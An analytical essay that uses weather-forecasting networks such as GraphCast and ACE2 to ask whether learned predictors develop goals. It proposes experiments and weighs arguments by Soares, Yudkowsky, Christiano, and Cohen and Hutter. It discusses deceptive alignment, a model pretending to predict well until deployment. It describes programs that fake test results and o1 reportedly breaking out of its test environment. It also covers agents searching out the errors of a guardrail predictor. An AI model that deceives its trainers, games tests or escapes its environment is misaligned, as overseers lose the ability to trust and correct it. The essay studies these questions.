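A model can learn even less about people from carbon dioxide in climate data. Human decisions cause most of the rise in carbon dioxide, but ACE2 receives it as a single global number that increases every year. Even if a network used this number to infer the year, it would not need to model why people burn fuel.

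### The systems compared

| System | Data | Loss | How far ahead training scores | Goal-like behaviour observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | Reanalysis | Squared error | 6 hours to 3 days | None |
| ACE2 | Reanalysis or physics-model output | Forecast error | 12 hours | None in runs of up to 1,000 years |
| DLESyM | Reanalysis and satellite data | Squared error | 1 day for air, 8 days for sea | None in a run of 1,000 years |
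| Martin and colleagues' network | DLESyM simulations, then reanalysis | Error in removing noise | Weeks, in one step | None |
| WeatherCraft before reward training | Reanalysis as tokens | Next-token prediction | 1 day | None |
| Aurora for air quality | Weather and pollution | Absolute error | Mostly single short steps | None |
| Tice and colleagues' language models | Text | Next-token prediction | One token | Choices that change with the data |
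| Decision Transformer | Situations, actions and returns | Error in the next action | One action, labelled with the later return | Acts to reach a requested return |

Goal-like behaviour does not increase with the training horizon in this table. The two systems scored on a single token or action show it, while the network scored weeks ahead does not. The form of the loss does not explain the difference either, since Li and colleagues first trained WeatherCraft to predict the next day's tokens with the same kind of loss as a language model, and it only forecast the weather.

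The data look like the best explanation, but comparisons between rows are confounded. The language models have nearly 190 times as many parameters as GraphCast and a different architecture. Researchers can also ask a language model what it would do but can't ask a weather model, so "none" in the table partly reflects the lack of a suitable test. Decision Transformer differs from the weather models in three ways at once: its data contain actions, its records include returns, and a program carries out its predictions.

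Comparisons within a single study are more reliable. Tice and colleagues varied only the training text. In their imitation test, Chen and colleagues used the same random records without the returns, and the model no longer succeeded. Size and architecture matter less for Decision Transformer than its name suggests. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a small, plain network that was also given the desired return and matched Decision Transformer on most of a set of simulated movement tasks.

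### An experiment that would separate the causes

Researchers could separate the effect of the data from the effect of the horizon by training the same kind of network with the same loss and varying the share of records that come from goal-seekers. Doering and colleagues' simulated town would suit this, because the researchers know where every walker is going, and they could add balloons that drift with the wind. Every record would be a list of positions on the same map, and the network would learn to predict the next position without being told whether a walker or a balloon was moving.

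The training would go as follows:

1. Make five data sets of equal size in which walkers supply 0, 1, 10, 50 or 100% of the records and balloons the rest.
2. Train networks on each set with a loss that covers either one step or 12, so that the horizon varies separately from the data.
3. Repeat this for two sizes of network and five random starting points. That makes 5 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 100 networks.
4. Train a further group on walkers that turn as often and as predictably as the others but have no destination. Without this group, an effect of purpose could be confused with an effect of complicated paths.

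The researchers would then show each network the beginning of a walker's path and use its predictions to move a marker around the map. They would close the usual street and count how often the marker still reached the walker's destination. If this happened more often as the share of walkers rose, whether the loss covered one step or 12, the data would be responsible. The longer horizon would be responsible if markers headed for particular places even in networks trained only on balloons, but only when the loss covered 12 steps.

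The most revealing test would start the marker on a balloon's path. A network that only imitates what it is predicting should let the marker drift. If the marker headed for the shops instead, the network would be applying goals learned from walkers to things that have no goals. Mixing human records into a weather model's data would then be risky even if people used the model only to forecast the weather.

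Small networks would keep the computation for all this manageable. Each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 hours of GPU time, whereas a town with 24 destinations needs very little. But a small network may be unable to learn goals that a larger one would, so finding no effect would be weak evidence about large models. Comparing the two sizes would give some indication of the trend.

A second version could use simulated weather. Sawada and colleagues' controller weakens a simulated cyclone by drying the air near it. Researchers could train a GraphCast-like network on simulated cyclones, varying the share steered by such a controller, without showing the network the controller. If they then changed the controller's target pressure, a network that had only memorized how steered storms usually weaken would forecast the old pressure. A network that could work out the new target from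 the first day of a storm would have learned to infer the controller's goal from weather data alone.

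## What weather models can and cannot show about learned predictors in general

Until someone runs such experiments, the case for or against goals in other predictors rests mostly on argument. The main arguments are about AI in general, so applying them to GraphCast is an inference that their proponents might not accept. But one can check whether the weather models meet each argument's premises.

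### Whether short-term training can produce long-term goals

One argument for goalless prediction starts from how little of the future the training loss covers:

1. Training keeps whatever lowers the loss.
2. A predictor's loss covers only a short stretch of output, such as the next word or the next six hours.
3. A goal about the distant future lowers that loss only if pursuing it also improves the short-term predictions.
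4. Training therefore gives such a goal no consistent reason to appear.

Language models illustrate the third premise. Suppose a model's loss averages 3 points per word on ordinary text, or 300 points for 100 words. If the model wrote "blah" 100 times instead, the loss might be 15 points for each of the first ten, which are unexpected, and 0.1 points for each of the other 90, when the pattern is obvious. The total would be 150 + 9 = 159. A model with the goal of minimizing total loss over its own text would therefore fill the page with "blah", despite the high early loss. Models trained to predict the next word do not do this. They sometimes get stuck in loops, but this is because each repeat is likely given the ones before it.

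The argument fits the weather models well. GraphCast could similarly make its later steps easier to predict by forecasting a dead calm on the first day. One-step training doesn't reward this, and multi-step training penalizes it, because the program compares every step with the real weather, which was not calm.

The third premise has a gap, however. A system with almost any long-term goal might predict accurately during training so that training doesn't change its goal, then pursue that goal after deployment. AI safety researchers call this deceptive alignment. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, trace the argument to a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues and try to rebut it along with five others. Part of the worry is that many long-term goals would lead to a low loss in this way, whereas very few short-term goals would, apart from the goal of a low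 loss itself.

GraphCast could deceive anyone in this way only if it represented that a training process exists and can change it, and its inputs contain no information about computers. Language models learn from web text, which contains a great deal about how people train AI, so the apparent absence of deception in weather models gives no reason to expect the same of language models.

It is also unclear how training would produce a deceptive network. Training changes a network in small steps, so a skilled deceiver would probably have to develop from a clumsy one. A clumsy one would sometimes wrongly conclude that training was over, issue a forecast meant to influence someone, and lose accuracy. Training would then weaken whatever had produced that forecast. But a network too weak to plan would simply predict, and it might learn to plan and to hide its plans at about the same time, leaving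 no clumsy stage for training to correct.

A low loss on the archive is compatible with any behaviour on inputs that never occurred in training, so it cannot show whether a learned predictor would scheme. A network could forecast every day in ERA5 perfectly and then predict sunshine everywhere once the planet became warmer than it ever was in the archive. It could also start to scheme at that point. Nobody expects the network to predict sunshine everywhere, even though the low loss allows it, so something besides the low loss would have to make scheming likely.

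Simplicity is the usual reason given for expecting weather networks not to develop goals. A network that runs a factory has to plan in the real world, and its simplest form may have one simple goal from which it plans everything else. A weather network doesn't need to plan in the real world, so the ability would add complexity without improving accuracy. However, planning might develop as a by-product of other abilities that hard prediction requires, such as searching through different ways of processing the data. Testing GraphCast for such a search would provide useful evidence.

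Developers could also unintentionally select for long-term goals when they try to remove cheating. For example, 95 of 100 AI programmers might fake their test results whenever doing so brings an immediate benefit, while the other 5 hold back because they are aiming at something later. If the developers look for fakes a week later and discard nine in ten of the programs that produced them, about 9.5 of the fakers remain, and the share of programs with long-term goals rises from 5% to 34%. A second check of the same kind raises it to 84%.

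Weather developers also repair faults that appear late in a forecast, and GraphCast's rollout training was partly such a repair. However, GraphCast cannot fake the ERA5 record. The closest it could come is altering the stored loss through a hardware fault. Certain patterns of memory use can flip bits in neighbouring parts of a chip, and a network's calculations might happen to produce such a pattern. GraphCast's training gives some protection because it calculates each adjustment from the formula for the loss, which does not include memory faults. Trying many networks and keeping the one with the lowest recorded loss lacks this protection. Developers do this on a small scale whenever they choose among finished versions of a model, as they did for ACE2.

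### Forecasting an outcome and achieving one

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues that long horizons and goals go together, in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*. His examples of long-horizon tasks are novel engineering projects on a large scale and a long series of books with a lot of foreshadowing. When he wrote, AI systems were poor at such tasks and did not seem to want much, and he claims that these were more or less the same fact. By "wanting" he means only something observable, which is that a system keeps turning back towards a target whatever gets in its way. His argument can be set out as follows:

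1. Long-horizon tasks run into obstacles that nobody can foresee.
2. A system completes such tasks reliably only if it returns to the same target after each obstacle.
3. Returning to a target in this way is what wanting means.
4. A system that is good at long-horizon tasks therefore wants things.

GraphCast forecasts ten days ahead and ACE2 has run for 1,000 simulated years, but neither is a counterexample, because a forecast has no obstacles in this sense. Suppose a cyclone is heading for an empty stretch of coast and an unexpected wind pushes it 200 kilometres north, towards a city. GraphCast's next forecast would move north with the storm, whereas a controller whose target was the empty coast would change its interventions to push the storm back.

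Achieving an outcome is also harder than predicting one because it requires responding to events as they happen. Soares points out that reality is too large and chaotic for anyone to write out a full plan in advance. If a controller can act on a storm once a day for ten days, and the storm can respond in three ways each day, a complete plan needs one instruction for the first day, three for the second, nine for the third and so on, for a total of 29,524. A controller that observes the storm each day needs to make only ten decisions, but it has to keep reasoning throughout. Sawada and colleagues' controller works this way, with a new forecast every hour. GenCast can run 50 forecasts from one starting state and stop, because it does not have to prepare a response to any of them.

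Soares's second premise does not apply to the weather models, so they do not refute his argument. They do count against the broader claim that anything able to model the distant future in detail must have desires about it. Soares does not make that claim in this argument.

Commenters whose replies are printed with the post dispute the step from ability to wanting. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objects that a system might be good at working out which action would produce the most X without wanting X. If it helps equally well when asked about Y instead, it has a general skill at working out consequences and no attachment to X. Another commenter adds that people could ask again whenever something unexpected happened, so the system would not need a lasting goal even though no plan can be complete.

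The weather case supports this reply on a small scale, because Ueyama and colleagues' search could use GenCast to increase rain as easily as to reduce it. But that search plans a single intervention and forecasts 12 hours past it, while the engineering projects Soares has in mind last for years and require many decisions.

Defenders of the post answer that the predictor and search together still want something. They treat wanting as a matter of degree, and whether people can see and control what a system wants as a separate question. Christiano replies that arguments about AI risk depend on that separate question. If a system pursues whatever target its prompt specifies, people can change the target by changing the prompt. Under the broad definition of wanting, the claim about long-horizon tasks is nearly true by definition, but it is not alarming until someone shows that the target is hidden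 or hard to change.

An AI could also be trained for a long task using short-term judgements. One commenter imagines an AI that works towards an objective for six months while a person rates each hour's actions by how promising they look. Such a system seems more likely to aim at the rater's approval than at the result six months away. ACE2 is a rough counterpart in meteorology, since its training loss covered 12 hours and its simulations ran for decades. It is much less certain that hourly ratings would be enough for difficult projects. The atmosphere follows the same laws at every step, so a model can repeat a good short step, whereas an engineering project needs different things at different stages.

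*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. It cites OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. Weather models have become far more effective since 2022 with no sign of drive, so the claim does not hold for every kind of AI. But o1 was working on open-ended problems, in which getting around an obstacle was a way to succeed, while weather models have only become better at a fixed calculation.

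### Whether a good predictor has to choose what to compute

In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that prediction itself requires goals. He says that even an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, would need goals to decide how to think, including what knowledge to acquire and how to choose among possible answers. People overlook this because answering can feel effortless. Someone who glances at a watch and says "7:30" does not notice wanting to answer, or the years of learning that made it possible.

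Cohen and Hutter restate the argument for AI that learns to imitate people:

1. To imitate people is to predict what they would do.
2. Very good prediction sometimes requires decisions about where to direct attention and what to think about.
3. Those decisions must serve a goal, which is an accurate prediction.
4. The best way to achieve most goals is to gain complete control over humanity first, if possible, and use all available resources.
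5. The part of the system that makes the decisions will recognize this and act on it.

The argument also applies to weather if its first premise is about the atmosphere instead of people. GraphCast then seems to be a counterexample to the second premise, because it runs the same 16 rounds of message passing on every input and still beat the best physics model in most comparisons.

The second premise includes the word "sometimes", though, and weather may be an unusually easy case. Multiplying two three-digit numbers by hand takes nine small multiplications whatever the digits are, but finding the smallest factor of a six-digit number can take anywhere from one trial division to 168, the number of primes below 1,000. A forecast step is more like the multiplication, since the same physical laws apply everywhere and most effects over six hours are fairly local. Predicting the next line of a mathematician's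 proof is more like finding the factor, because it may require a little thought or a great deal.

GraphCast is therefore a counterexample to the claim that all excellent prediction requires choosing what to compute. It does not test the claim for subjects where the work varies greatly from one question to the next.

Yudkowsky also makes a weaker point, which does apply to GraphCast. Good answers are a tiny fraction of all possible outputs, so producing them requires some powerful optimization. For GraphCast, that optimization happened during training, which produced a fixed calculation. The need for optimization does not show that the calculation itself optimizes anything.

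In some weather models, including Aurora and Pangu-Weather, attention determines how much information each block of air takes from its neighbours, and this varies with the weather there. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen counts attention among the actions a network can take within its own computation. This is a weak sense of "action", because the network computes its attention directly, without comparing the results of different choices. The scheduler in ARROW does make such comparisons, although its goal concerns only forecast error.

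Cohen and Hutter dispute the fourth and fifth premises, so they do not need to deny that a predictor could contain a part with goals. They argue that control over humanity is mainly useful for long-term goals, and that accurate prediction is a short-term goal. Their main objection concerns what the goal-directed part would believe about its own actions.

Suppose developers let GraphCast choose how many rounds to run over each region. The part that chooses needs a model of what its choices lead to. In Cohen and Hutter's Model N, a choice affects only the computation and the accuracy of the forecast. In Model M, it also affects the outside world, for instance through electrical side effects of the computation. Both models fit the past equally well, because in normal use no choice has had a visible effect outside the computer before the forecast was finished. But Model M needs extra details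 about effects that have never occurred. If each extra yes-or-no detail halves a model's plausibility, 20 of them make it about a million times less plausible.

Cohen and Hutter argue that Model M requires extra complexity even if the predictor already has a good model of the Earth and the computers on it, including its own. Their reason is that choosing requires a model of what would happen under the choices one does not make, while an accurate model of the Earth contains only the choice that was actually made. Model M must therefore also connect every other possible choice to a change in the modeled computer, and that connection always adds complexity.

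The reply is even stronger for GraphCast, because a network trained on data about air and water would first have to learn the concept of a computer. For a language model, the extra complexity is smaller, and the reply depends on how strongly training favours simple models. The reply also fails once the predictor's predictions have visible effects. If an agency seeded clouds in response to the forecasts and developers trained the model on the results, Model M would fit the data better than Model N.

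Developers could test the second premise better on weather by building this adjustable GraphCast. Running eight rounds on 90% of the mesh and 88 on the remaining 10% would take the same total computation as 16 rounds everywhere. If the extra rounds greatly improved cyclone forecasts, choosing what to compute would matter for weather forecasting. Researchers could then check whether the part that allocates the rounds responds to anything besides forecast error.

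Cohen and Hutter discuss a stranger argument, taken from a 2016 post by Christiano, which does not depend on choosing computations or on data about people. A very powerful predictor might consider the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere are producing its data and will one day insert a false value that serves their own interests. A predictor that took this seriously would output the false value, carrying out their plan without having a goal of its own. Cohen and Hutter answer that these beings would have to pick our world out of a range of possible worlds, and that it is simpler to suppose the data come from a world in that range without any beings to pick it. Nothing suggests that a network of GraphCast's size could represent such a hypothesis.

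### Whether people will leave predictors as they are

Even if predictors don't need goals, people may have reasons to turn them into agents. Branwen gives two, and the first is economic. If human approval takes half the time of each decision a trading program makes, even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed. The same limit applies to storm evacuations. GraphCast cut the time for a forecast from about an hour to a minute, but if officials then need five hours to decide on an evacuation, the whole process only shrinks from about six hours to five. Automating the officials' decision would save much more time.

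The second reason is that agents can become better predictors by choosing their data. Suppose a researcher wants to find, to the nearest hundredth of a degree, the temperature at which rain turns to snow under fixed conditions, and knows it lies within a ten-degree range. Measuring at random temperatures would take about a thousand attempts. Always measuring at the midpoint of the remaining range would take ten, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Branwen adds that an agent can always decline to act, so with enough training it should do at least as well as a system that cannot act.

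GraphCast made excellent forecasts without being able to request new measurements, so excellent forecasts don't require agency, though an agent might do better still. Pu and colleagues' search with FuXi finds the places where an error in the starting state would most reduce the accuracy of a typhoon forecast. A program could send research aircraft to take measurements there. It would be acting in the world to make its forecasts more accurate, and more aircraft would help it do that, even if it had no preference about where the typhoon went.

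Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, as Branwen summarizes it, predicts that narrow tools will win economically despite these advantages. Weather services fit that prediction so far, since they run separate models for the atmosphere, waves and air pollution, and people decide what to do with the results. But Drexler does not dismiss the risks from agents. In a passage quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he writes that the importance of such concerns is "assumed, not debated". The post argues that if people can build well-behaved agents, partly out of tools, they can probably build misaligned ones the same way.

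### A predictor designed to stay free of goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose building an AI that has no goals by design. Their "Scientist AI" would have a world model that generates theories to explain the data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. They argue that a system can model agents such as humans without being an agent itself.

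The weather models already have some of the safeguards that Bengio and colleagues propose. One is a training objective that does not depend on interactions with the real world, which training on an archive provides. Another is the absence of any persistent memory through which a plan could continue, and GraphCast keeps nothing from one forecast to the next.

Another safeguard in the plan is a training objective with a single solution, so that only the data determines the answers. Squared error determines a single best forecast for each starting state in the archive, but not for states unlike any of those. FourCastNet failed on the strongest cyclones after training without them, which shows how wrong forecasts for unfamiliar states can be. A Scientist AI would face this problem more often, because people would want to ask it about untried inventions and policies. It would also have to explain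 its reasoning in a form that people can check, which no weather model does.

One proposed use of the Scientist AI is to act as a guardrail for AI agents. Suppose an agent that runs a dam proposes to hold back more water, and the Scientist AI estimates a 3% chance of a flood. If the operators accept no more than 1%, the guardrail blocks the action. The guardrail needs no goal of its own, but its errors become important when the agent can search for them. If it wrongly passes one dangerous proposal in a thousand, and an agent tries 5,000 independent variations, the chance that at least one gets through is over 99%.

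Such searches can succeed against a predictor without goals. Ueyama and colleagues tested an adversarial attack on GenCast that removed nearly all of the predicted rain, apparently by exploiting a weakness in the model. A guardrail would have to withstand this kind of search by an agent that might be more capable than the researchers' program.

### What one example can establish

A single exception refutes the claim that nothing can model the distant future in detail without having goals. Physics models were exceptions decades before GraphCast, but people wrote those by hand. If GraphCast has no goals, then training can produce such a system too. The evidence from its training and behaviour that it has none is strong, but nobody has run the internal tests for planning during a rollout.

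One example of a long-range predictor without goals does not show how common such predictors are. Suppose the five best-known weather models were independent random draws from all long-range predictors, and none had goals. The true share with goals could still be as high as 45%, because five draws would then include none with goals about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Even this calculation overstates the evidence, because the five models share much of their training data and none of them predicts human affairs.

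The weather models differ in loss and size, although none is as large as the biggest language models. Their data vary least and nearly always describe the physical world.

A rough calculation shows what this means for the two readings of the weather models. The figures are only for illustration, and they start by giving three hypotheses equal weight:

| Hypothesis | Weight before | Chance that weather models have no goals | Weight after |
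|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range modelling usually brings goals, whatever the data | 33.3% | 10% | 4.8% |
| Goals appear only with certain data or rewards | 33.3% | 99% | 47.6% |
| Prediction stays free of goals in general | 33.3% | 99% | 47.6% |

The weather models are strong evidence against the first hypothesis, but they don't favor either of the other two, which both predict the same result. More weather models would not help decide between those two, but a single predictor trained on human records could, if researchers had good tests for goals. Suppose such a predictor turned out to have no goals, and the chance of that result was 10% under the first hypothesis, 30% under the second and 95% under the third. The probability of the third hypothesis would then rise to about 75%, and the probability of the second would fall to about 24%.
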